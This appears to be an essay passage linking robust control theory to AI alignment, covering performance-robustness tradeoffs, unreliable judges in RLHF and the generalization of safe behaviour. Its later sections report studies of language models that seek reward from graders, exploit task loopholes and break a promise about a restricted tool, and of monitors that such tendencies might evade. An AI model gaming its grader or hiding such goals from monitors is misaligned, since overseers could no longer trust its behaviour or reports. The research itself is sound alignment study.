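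The highway example shows the pattern. As before, $\dot{x} = x + u + w$ and the cost is $3x^2 + u^2$. If $w$ is random noise of unit intensity, a controller with gain $K$ has an average cost of

$$3 + \frac{(K-3)^2}{2(K-1)}.$$

| Bound $\gamma$ | Gain $K$ | Average cost in random noise | Largest amplification of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LQR) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 1.63 |
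| 2 | 3.74 | 3.10 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 4.74 | 3.40 | 1.35 |
| 1.2 | 7.80 | 4.70 | 1.17 |
| 1.1 | 12.87 | 7.10 | 1.09 |

Reducing the largest amplification from 1.73 to 1.50 raises the average cost by only 3%, but reducing it from 1.17 to 1.09 raises the cost by half. The first reductions add little because, near its minimum, the cost rises only in proportion to the square of the change in the gain.

Lee and colleagues prove that for discrete-time linear plants with a fully measured state, the extra cost lies between two limits:

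$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2 \eta^2}{\gamma^4} \;\le\; \text{extra cost} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on other features of the plant. $\nu$ measures *controllability*, or how easily the controls can move the state in the direction where they are weakest. $\eta$ measures how far disturbances can push the state in the direction where they are strongest, with the LQR controller running. Robustness therefore sacrifices little performance if the controls can steer the plant well in every direction, but a lot if disturbances can easily push the plant around.

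If the highway's traffic light had half its assumed effect, and the engineer knew this, a bound of $\gamma = 3$ would raise the average cost by 19% instead of 0.6%. The plants that most need protection may be the ones where it raises the average cost most.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, prove similar limits for estimating a state from noisy measurements. In estimation, the performance lost to robustness depends on *observability*, or how much the measurements reveal about each part of the state. In their simulations of controllers that must also estimate the state, weak controls and poor measurements together made the tradeoff more severe.

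### When ignoring the uncertainty works better

Engineers often learn a plant's model from data, and the error in the model then shrinks as the data accumulate. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, propose a robust procedure for this case:

1. Run experiments on the plant and fit a linear model to the results.
2. Estimate how far the model could be from the truth.
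3. Design a controller that is stable for every plant within that distance and limits the worst-case cost.

Let $\zeta$ be the estimation error multiplied by the largest amplification in the ideal closed loop. If $\zeta$ is at most one fifth, the controller's cost is provably at most $1 + 5\zeta$ times the lowest possible cost. For example, when $\zeta$ is 0.02, the controller's cost is at most 10% above the lowest possible.

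The simpler alternative is *certainty equivalence*, which means designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that its excess cost is at most proportional to the *square* of the estimation error $\varepsilon$, once the error is small enough:

$$\text{excess cost} \le C\varepsilon^2.$$

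Halving the error halves the robust bound but quarters the certainty-equivalence bound. With $N$ experiments, the error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces the robust bound to a tenth and the certainty-equivalence bound to a hundredth. But $C$ can be very large, and certainty equivalence has no guarantee until the error is much smaller than the robust method requires.

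An example in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows why. A quantity grows by 5% per step without intervention, and the cost function gives intervention a weight of 1,000 and the quantity itself a weight of 1. A designer who estimates the growth at 1% chooses a controller that removes about 4.2% per step. The quantity still grows by about 0.8% per step, so the cost grows without limit. The next table gives the excess cost for other estimates.

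| Growth rate the designer assumes | Excess cost when the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 3% | 26% |
| 2% | 193% |
| 1% | Unlimited |
| 10%, as a precaution | 29% |

Suppose the designer knows only that the rate is between 0% and 10%, and plans for 10%. The resulting loss is 29% higher than necessary, but the quantity stays under control for every rate in the range. A designer who estimates 4% does much better by trusting the estimate, while one who estimates 2% would do better to plan for 10%. Neither can tell from the estimate alone whether to trust it, so they also need to know how accurate it is.

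Fujinami and colleagues also improved the bound for robust control. Their robust controller minimizes the largest regret over an ellipsoid of plausible plants, which is narrow in directions where the data are informative and wide elsewhere. Its excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, the same rate as certainty equivalence, so robustness doesn't require the slower rate in the earlier bound. The robust bound still has a larger constant than the certainty-equivalence bound. With 18 unknown parameters, the constant is roughly 18 times as large if only one parameter matters to the cost, and about the same if they all matter equally. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this gap is real but haven't proved it.

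*Domain randomization* minimizes the average cost over the ellipsoid instead of the largest regret. In the paper's simulations of a three-state plant, both this method and robust control stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. As data accumulated, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. For that plant, averaging over a well-chosen set gave much of robust control's protection with a smaller loss of performance.

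A similar calculation applies to RLHF, because its objective is also flat near its maximum. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation $s$ over the answers the trained model gives, and $s$ is small compared with the KL coefficient $\beta$. If the RLHF objective used the intended reward, the trained model would fall short of the best score by about

$$\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, errors of 0.1 cause a loss of about 0.005, and errors of 0.2 cause a loss of about 0.02. A developer with a reward model this accurate has little reason to give up performance for robustness. The approximation fails for the large errors that reward hacking exploits, just as certainty equivalence fails for the designer who estimates 1%.

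### An unreliable judge

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, measure the price when the source of preferences is unreliable. A judge, which may be a group of people or a reward model, compares answers that the language model produces during training. The uncertainty set contains every judge whose probability of preferring one answer to another is within $\rho$ of the actual judge's. The worst-case loss then has a simple form:

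$$L_{\text{robust}} = L + \rho\beta\,\mathbb{E}|h|.$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss, and $h$ measures how much training has changed the relative log-probability of two answers. The average $\mathbb{E}|h|$ is the *sensitivity penalty*. The more strongly the model has learned to favor some answers over others, the more harm a wrong judge can do.

The test used a toy setting, with 12 fixed answers to each prompt and a seven-parameter policy, and did not involve training a language model. The judge's probabilities were off by up to 7.5 percentage points, always in favor of a superficial style that conflicted with the true reward. The table also includes ordinary training with a tuned KL penalty.

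| | Ordinary training | Robust training | Tuned KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under the ideal judge | 0.6923 | 0.6931 | 0.6930 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 0.4928 | 0.0025 | 0.0385 |
| Loss under the worst judge | 0.6960 | 0.6932 | 0.6933 |

Robust training seems to sacrifice little performance, since it raises the ideal loss by about 0.1% and nearly eliminates the sensitivity. Li and colleagues also moved the judge gradually from the ideal to the worst, and robust training became the better choice about 23% of the way there. That point came at 42% with judge errors of up to 5 points and at 9% with errors of up to 10 points.

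However, a model that never departs from the reference policy has a sensitivity penalty of zero and a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.6931, under any judge. The robust model's figures are almost identical, so it probably learned very little. Ordinary training improved on that baseline by only 0.0008 under the ideal judge, and robust training achieved almost none of that gain.

That may still have been the right decision. Under the worst judge, ordinary training scored 0.0029 below the reference policy, a loss more than three times its gain under the ideal judge. If the worst judge is a serious possibility, ordinary training isn't worth the risk. A developer who thinks that judge is unlikely could choose a smaller set. Li and colleagues found that a set one fortieth as wide kept the true reward within 0.001 of ordinary training's. They call the choice of width a "risk-tolerance problem", which the robust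 objective doesn't solve.

### Who sets the price

In every field, the performance lost to robustness depends on the size and shape of the uncertainty set and on the criterion for a good decision. Some fields have more evidence than others for these choices.

| Method | Main choice that sets the price | Who makes it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's estimator | The cap $k$ | The analyst, from the expected contamination |
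| H-infinity control | The bound $\gamma$ | The engineer, within limits set by the hardware |
| Robust control from data | The confidence level of the ellipsoid | The engineer, with data fixing its size and shape |
| Training with an unreliable judge | The width $\rho$ | The developer, from raters' disagreement or tolerance for risk |
| Planning for correlated rewards | The correlation $r$ | The designer, with no principled method |

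Robust control from data is in the best position because, if the plant is linear, the ellipsoid contains it with a probability the engineer chose in advance and shrinks as data accumulate. By contrast, more comparisons from the same judge would give a better estimate of that judge's probabilities but not of how far they are from the ideal judge's, so the developer can't reduce $\rho$ just by collecting more of the same data.

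The last two rows also involve both a technical choice and a moral one. Someone has to decide how much ordinary usefulness to give up for protection against an unlikely disaster, and the people a disaster would harm may not be the ones who benefit from the usefulness.

### Structure and regret

Defenders of robust methods reply that much of the performance loss comes from badly chosen uncertainty sets. Suppose the effect of the highway's traffic light may be up to three times as strong as the model assumes, but never weaker. The small-gain theorem uses only the size of an error, so the engineer needs a set that allows a change of 200% in any direction. This set includes a light with no effect, which no controller could use to clear the highway. If the set instead contains only constant effects between one and three times the assumed one, the ordinary LQR controller already works for all of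 them, so the engineer gets robustness without any loss of performance.

Dean and colleagues note that methods that use such structure are much less conservative than the small-gain approach. Exact solutions are computationally intractable in general, but engineers have effective approximations. Using structure therefore reduces the performance lost to robustness but requires more computation.

Changing the criterion can help too. Lee and colleagues list regret minimization among recent attempts to make robust control less conservative, and Fujinami and colleagues obtained their faster rate for a regret criterion. Wang and colleagues' full regret method also did much better than ordinary DRO in their language-model benchmark, though the comparison was somewhat uneven.

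These replies are strong in control engineering, where an engineer can measure the light and confirm that it is never weaker than assumed. For rewards, keeping the performance loss similarly small requires knowing which errors are impossible. The feature-based sets for traffic and the pandemic, for example, kept the loss small only because they left out the features that made the proxies wrong.

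## Does a trained agent inherit the guarantee?

Suppose a designer has an uncertainty set that contains the intended reward, and she accepts the lost performance. Her theorem's bound holds for the exact solution of a robust problem. But she deploys a neural network that approximately solves a sampled version of that problem, and its worst case may be much worse than the bound.

### Three gaps

Let $b$ be the theorem's bound on the loss of the exact solution. For the trained policy, let $L(u)$ be the true loss under an error $u$, and $\hat L(u)$ the loss in the situations that training used. During training, an adversary looks for damaging errors, but it can search only a part $A$ of the uncertainty set $U$. The true worst case is then

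$$\max_U L = b + \underbrace{\big[\max_A \hat L - b\big]}_{\text{solver}} + \underbrace{\big[\max_U \hat L - \max_A \hat L\big]}_{\text{adversary}} + \underbrace{\big[\max_U L - \max_U \hat L\big]}_{\text{generalization}}.$$

For example, suppose the theorem limits the wait at a traffic light to 4 minutes. After training, the longest wait the adversary can produce is 4.5 minutes, so the solver gap is half a minute. A demand pattern the adversary never tried would produce a 6-minute wait at the same intersections, which adds an adversary gap of 1.5 minutes. At an intersection that training didn't include, the wait reaches 9 minutes, which adds a generalization gap of 3 minutes.

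The designer can observe the solver gap by comparing $b$ with the training results. The gap can be large. The max-min policies trained against all correlated rewards had lower worst-case performance than a copy of the reference policy would have had.

The adversary gap is harder to notice, because training ends when the adversary stops finding failures, whether or not any remain. Suppose the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A day of searching finds the first 15, and a thousand times as much computing power finds only 10 more. Millions of users may still come across the rest.

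Designers usually estimate the generalization gap by testing on situations they kept out of training. This works only if those situations resemble the ones that matter. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a case where they can't. An AI system must behave well on "dangerous inputs", meaning contexts where it could successfully go rogue. Nobody can safely test it on those inputs, so good behavior has to carry over from inputs where failure would be harmless.

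### A controller whose guarantee covers its own learning

Some learning systems do have guarantees that survive all this. In *adaptive control*, a controller learns about the plant while running it. Papers in the 1980s showed that classical adaptive controllers could fail when the plant differed from the assumed kind of model. Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, proved that a different design tolerates a substantial error of this kind. Their plant is

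$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + f_t,$$

where the state $x_t$ consists of $d$ numbers, $u_t$ is the control and $f_t$ is an outside disturbance. The controller knows neither $A$ nor $B$. The term $w_t$ is the plant's departure from a linear model, and an adversary may choose it after seeing the whole history, provided that its total size never exceeds $h$ times the total size of the states so far. The controller works as follows:

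1. Apply a large control along each axis in turn, and estimate $B$ from the response.
2. Push the state a long way along each axis, release it for one step, and estimate $A$ from where it goes.
3. From then on, choose the control that would cancel the estimated dynamics, $u_t = -\hat B^{-1}\hat A x_t$.
4. If the states ever grow larger than the assumed level of disturbance allows, raise that level and start again.

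Suppose the plant has one state, which doubles at every step without control, and the controller already knows $B$. The controller pushes the state to 1,000, then applies no input for one step. If $h$ is 1/12 and outside disturbances are small, the next state lies between about 1,917 and 2,083. The estimated growth factor is then off by at most 0.083, so when the controller cancels the estimated growth, at most about a twelfth of the state carries over to the next step.

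The theorem covers errors up to

$$h \le \frac{1}{12\sqrt d},$$

and limits the gain from disturbances to states to $(Md/L)^{O(d)}$. Here $M$ is an upper limit on the size of $A$ and $B$, and $L$ is a lower limit on the effect of the control in the direction where it is weakest. With ten states, the controller tolerates an error of 2.6%. The small-gain theorem would allow far less, because any controller for such an unknown plant must have a gain that grows exponentially with $d$, and the tolerable error is the inverse of the gain. With $M = 10$ and ten states, that is on the order of one part in ten billion.

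None of the three gaps arises here. The controller does a few exact matrix calculations, so there is no approximate solver. The proof covers every disturbance and model error of the permitted size, so nobody has to search for the bad ones. And the controller learns from the plant it will control, so it doesn't have to generalize to another. The robust bandit algorithms have guarantees of this type too.

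But the bound is so loose that it offers little practical protection. Chen and colleagues give the constant in their proof as $(4^{14}M^8d^2/L^2)^d$. Even with one state variable, $M = 2$ and $L = 1$, the bound allows the state to grow to 69 billion times the size of the disturbance.

The assumptions also exclude language-model agents. The plant must be *fully actuated*, meaning the controls can push the state in every direction, and the controller must observe the whole state and be given $M$ and $L$ in advance. An agent that answers email can influence only a few things and sees very little of the world, and there is no known limit on how strongly the world will react to it. It also can't start by taking enormous actions to see what happens. Chen and colleagues leave plants with fewer controls as an open problem. An algorithm from 1988 handles them, but it can take exponential time, and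 its gain bound is even worse.

For some plants, no algorithm could help. Chen and colleagues describe one with two states that both double at each step. The control acts directly only on the second state, which affects the first with strength $\epsilon$. A model error of size $\epsilon$ can cancel that connection, and then no control can stop the first state from growing.

### Robust behavior is harder to copy

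An agent that performs many tasks can't always learn each one on the spot, so it has to generalize from the tasks it saw in training. Robustness can make this harder. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, a linear plant in which each task is a cost matrix $Q$. Each $Q$ has a best ordinary controller, the LQR, and a best controller against worst-case disturbances, from H-infinity theory. A student sees the right controllers for some values of $Q$ and must work out the controllers for the others.

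The difficulty depends on how abruptly the right controller changes with the task. The *Lipschitz constant* of a map $K$ from tasks to controllers measures this:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \ne Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|}.$$

If the constant is 2, a new task at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest training task needs a controller that differs from that task's controller by at most 0.2. If the constant is 50, the difference can be as large as 5, and the student has no example showing in which direction the controller should change.

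A plant with one state is enough to show why robustness raises the constant. Let $x_{t+1} = x_t/4 + u_t + w_t$, with the cost $qx^2 + u^2$ and the controller $u = -\kappa x$. The LQR gain follows from the Riccati equation. The robust controller minimizes the largest amplification of a disturbance, whose square is

$$\frac{q + \kappa^2}{\big(1 - |\tfrac14 - \kappa|\big)^2}.$$

The solution is $\kappa = 4q/3$ until the gain reaches 1/4, where it stops.

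| Weight $q$ | Ordinary gain | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.250 |

At its steepest, the robust gain rises five times as fast as the ordinary one, and then its slope changes abruptly. Suppose a student learns both controllers perfectly at $q = 0.05$ and $q = 1$ and interpolates linearly between those points. At $q = 0.2$, its error is 0.013 for the ordinary gain and 0.154 for the robust gain, about twelve times as large.

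Slutzky and colleagues prove a general version for plants that are stable enough and whose matrices are symmetric and commute with one another:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

$R$ is the fixed control cost, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how far the extreme values of $A$, $B$ and $R$ occur in the same direction. The coefficient can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1. It is two thirds in the one-state example, so the theorem doesn't establish that the robust map is steeper there, although the robust map's constant is five times as large. The coefficient is large only if $\|A\|$ is small. The plant then settles almost unaided and needs little control of either kind, so the theorem's result is strongest where mistakes may matter least.

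The experiments are better evidence. In randomly drawn plants with four states, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently higher with robustness, even when the theorem's conditions failed. Slutzky and colleagues then trained students to imitate a safe teacher or an unsafe one in three settings:

- In *linear control*, with ten states, the student had to produce controllers for new cost matrices. In one version it had the exact controller for every training task, and in another it had a limited sample.
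- In *quadcopter navigation*, a three-layer neural network set the thrust of four rotors to fly a simulated drone to a target. One safe teacher avoided forbidden cubes of space. Another had trained against an adversary that pushed the drone.
- In *customer relationship management* (CRM), a small Llama model with about a billion parameters used a simulated web browser to handle records. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in its instructions, such as warning the user about an invalid email address.

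The table shows the imitation error, the distance between the student's output and the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact controllers | Safe | 0 | 1,266 |
| | Unsafe | 0 | 14 |
| Linear, limited sample | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Safe, resists pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
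| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| CRM | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In every setting, the students imitated both kinds of teacher fairly well on the training tasks, and a designer who checked only those tasks would have seen almost no difference between the two. On new tasks, the students imitated the safe teacher much less well. This effect was far smaller for the language model but still clear. Its error on new tasks rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one.

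Slutzky and colleagues list several limits. They study only imitation, so agents that learn from trial and error might do better. The theory covers linear plants and resistance to disturbances but not avoiding forbidden states, and only the state cost varies between tasks. It uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of generalizing and relies on earlier work to connect the two. The error measures distance from the teacher's actions, not the number of crashes or leaked records.

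An engineer with a linear plant can avoid the problem by solving the Riccati equation for each new cost. Nobody has such an equation for a task like "file this customer's complaint without exposing private data", so a language-model agent has to generalize from its training tasks. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for task representations with a simpler connection to safe behavior.

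### Learning to follow the grader

The students in these experiments failed because they were imprecise. By 2018, alignment researchers were distinguishing such *benign* failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from *malign* ones, in which it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Goal misgeneralization is a malign failure. More generally, an agent could fail malignly by learning to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

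*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

A model that follows its grader is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developer, because the two usually want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code and the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the copies use the style:

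$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, developer against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, developer for}).$$

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. The grader's and developer's preferences need to conflict because a model given information only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it.

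They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and the developer, the gap stayed small.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. This belief had little effect on the early version's behavior.

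The measure was checked on models whose tendencies were already known. Training the model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tasks raised its gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. In a test with short programs, models trained to flatter a particular authority showed the largest gap for that authority.

OpenAI also reports so much elaborate reasoning about tests and grading by the end of capabilities-focused training that researchers found it hard to say whether a model thought it was in an evaluation. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

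Reward-seeking limits what a robust objective can achieve, because an agent that wants only to satisfy the grader can have as little regret in training as one that wants what the designer intended. A regret bound then covers only situations in which a grader is present or the agent believes one is, so bounding the agent's training loss does not constrain what it will do once it concludes that nobody is grading.

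### Does variety help?

The grid-world experiments gave some reason for hope, because an adversary that varied the mazes taught the mouse to look for cheese instead of going to a corner. Recent theory suggests, however, that adding more variety may encourage reward-seeking rather than eliminate every unintended goal.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training changes a model's habits with the *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies the probability of an answer by $1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $r$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\eta$ is the step size. If $z$ measures some trait of an answer, the average level of the trait changes by

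$$\Delta \bar z = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, r).$$

A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to earn more reward, even if the reward function ignores it. In the paper's toy experiment, reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that happened to accompany good actions became more common, and traits that accompanied poor ones became rarer. A trait that no sampled action displayed couldn't change. This also explains part of the adversary gap, because training can't reinforce a cautious response to blocked ramps if no ramp is blocked during training.

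Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use these measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One hypothesis, from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It is based on a mathematical toy model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start.

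A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a trick that works in one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as a general strategy, and training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which makes a successful strategy 1% more likely relative to the others. If all the updates come from that one environment, both strategies gain equally and the trick remains 1,000 times as likely. If the updates are split evenly across ten environments, each trick gains from only 100 of them, which multiplies its relative likelihood by 2.7. The general strategy gains from all 1,000, which multiplies its relative likelihood by about 21,000 and makes it about eight times as likely as the trick. This assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others, which is only partly true in real training.

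Variety in training favors general strategies, which include both reward-seeking and doing what the user asked. The two are rewarded differently when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong thing in 1% of updates, only reward-seeking benefits, and each mistake makes it 1% stronger relative to doing what the user asked. Reward-seeking would then gain a relative advantage of about 10% after 1,000 updates and a factor of about 21,000 after 100,000.

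Adversarial variety in training levels works against some wrong goals and not others. A mouse that heads for the corner loses reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so levels that expose this goal also train it away. An agent that seeks reward itself could be exposed only on levels where the grader is wrong, and on those levels it earns more reward than an agent with the intended goal. If an adversary found such levels, training on them would strengthen the reward-seeking unless someone corrected the reward first.

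It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, found such behavior harder to produce than expected. Learning to cheat on one problem seemed not to make the Qwen 3 models cheat on others, but the GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. Exploiting a loophole is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model reasons about its grader, because the model may have learned only one trick, such as skipping difficult tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that motivations of this kind will arise, and notes that some training techniques may let models with good motivations earn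 almost as much reward as models with these.

Varied training can also target good behavior directly. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and education. The conversations tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. The model improved on most of more than 50 separate tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model with their own data, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

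These results are encouraging about the model's behavior, but they don't establish its motive. A model that had learned that graders reward honesty would also score well on tests of honesty. The belief-changing experiment could help distinguish the two. If researchers convinced a model trained this way that its grader now preferred successful lies, and the model stayed honest, that would be much better evidence that it wasn't just trying to please its grader than another high score would be.

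### Attempts since 2018

In 2018, alignment researchers discussed three main approaches to worst-case performance. *Adversarial training* means searching for inputs that cause a catastrophe and training on them, *verification* means proving that no such input exists, and *transparency* means inspecting the network's internals for signs of how it might fail. All three were existing methods with known weaknesses.

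Adversarial training has advanced the most, through methods such as regret-seeking adversaries, but the adversary can still miss failures that will eventually occur in the world. One proposed remedy is to let the adversary alter part of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. Højmark and colleagues did something similar in their experiments by training the model further to change its beliefs. They explain that a model may distrust claims in its prompt, so an adversary limited to writing prompts might never reveal how the model would act if it believed them.

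Neural networks were hard to verify because they were large and there was nothing precise to prove about them. Guaranteed safe AI is the most developed attempt to overcome these obstacles, but its successes so far are with conventional software. For reinforcement learning, the problem is still at the research-agenda stage. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks researchers to prove when agents can't exploit their rewards or deliberately underperform.

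The argument for transparency was that training can make part of a network competent only if that part is active during training. A malign failure requires competence, so it should depend on parts that were already active, and researchers could look for them by running the network on ordinary training data. Reward-seeking fits this argument well, because a model that reasons about its grader can use that reasoning in every graded episode. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, where a monitor read the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

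They recommend checking for reward-seeking during training. It is less clear what developers should do when they find it. If they penalize the signs that a monitor detects, training may remove the signs but not the goal. The Price equation describes this too. A form of reward-seeking that the monitor misses keeps its reward, so it becomes more common as the detectable forms disappear.
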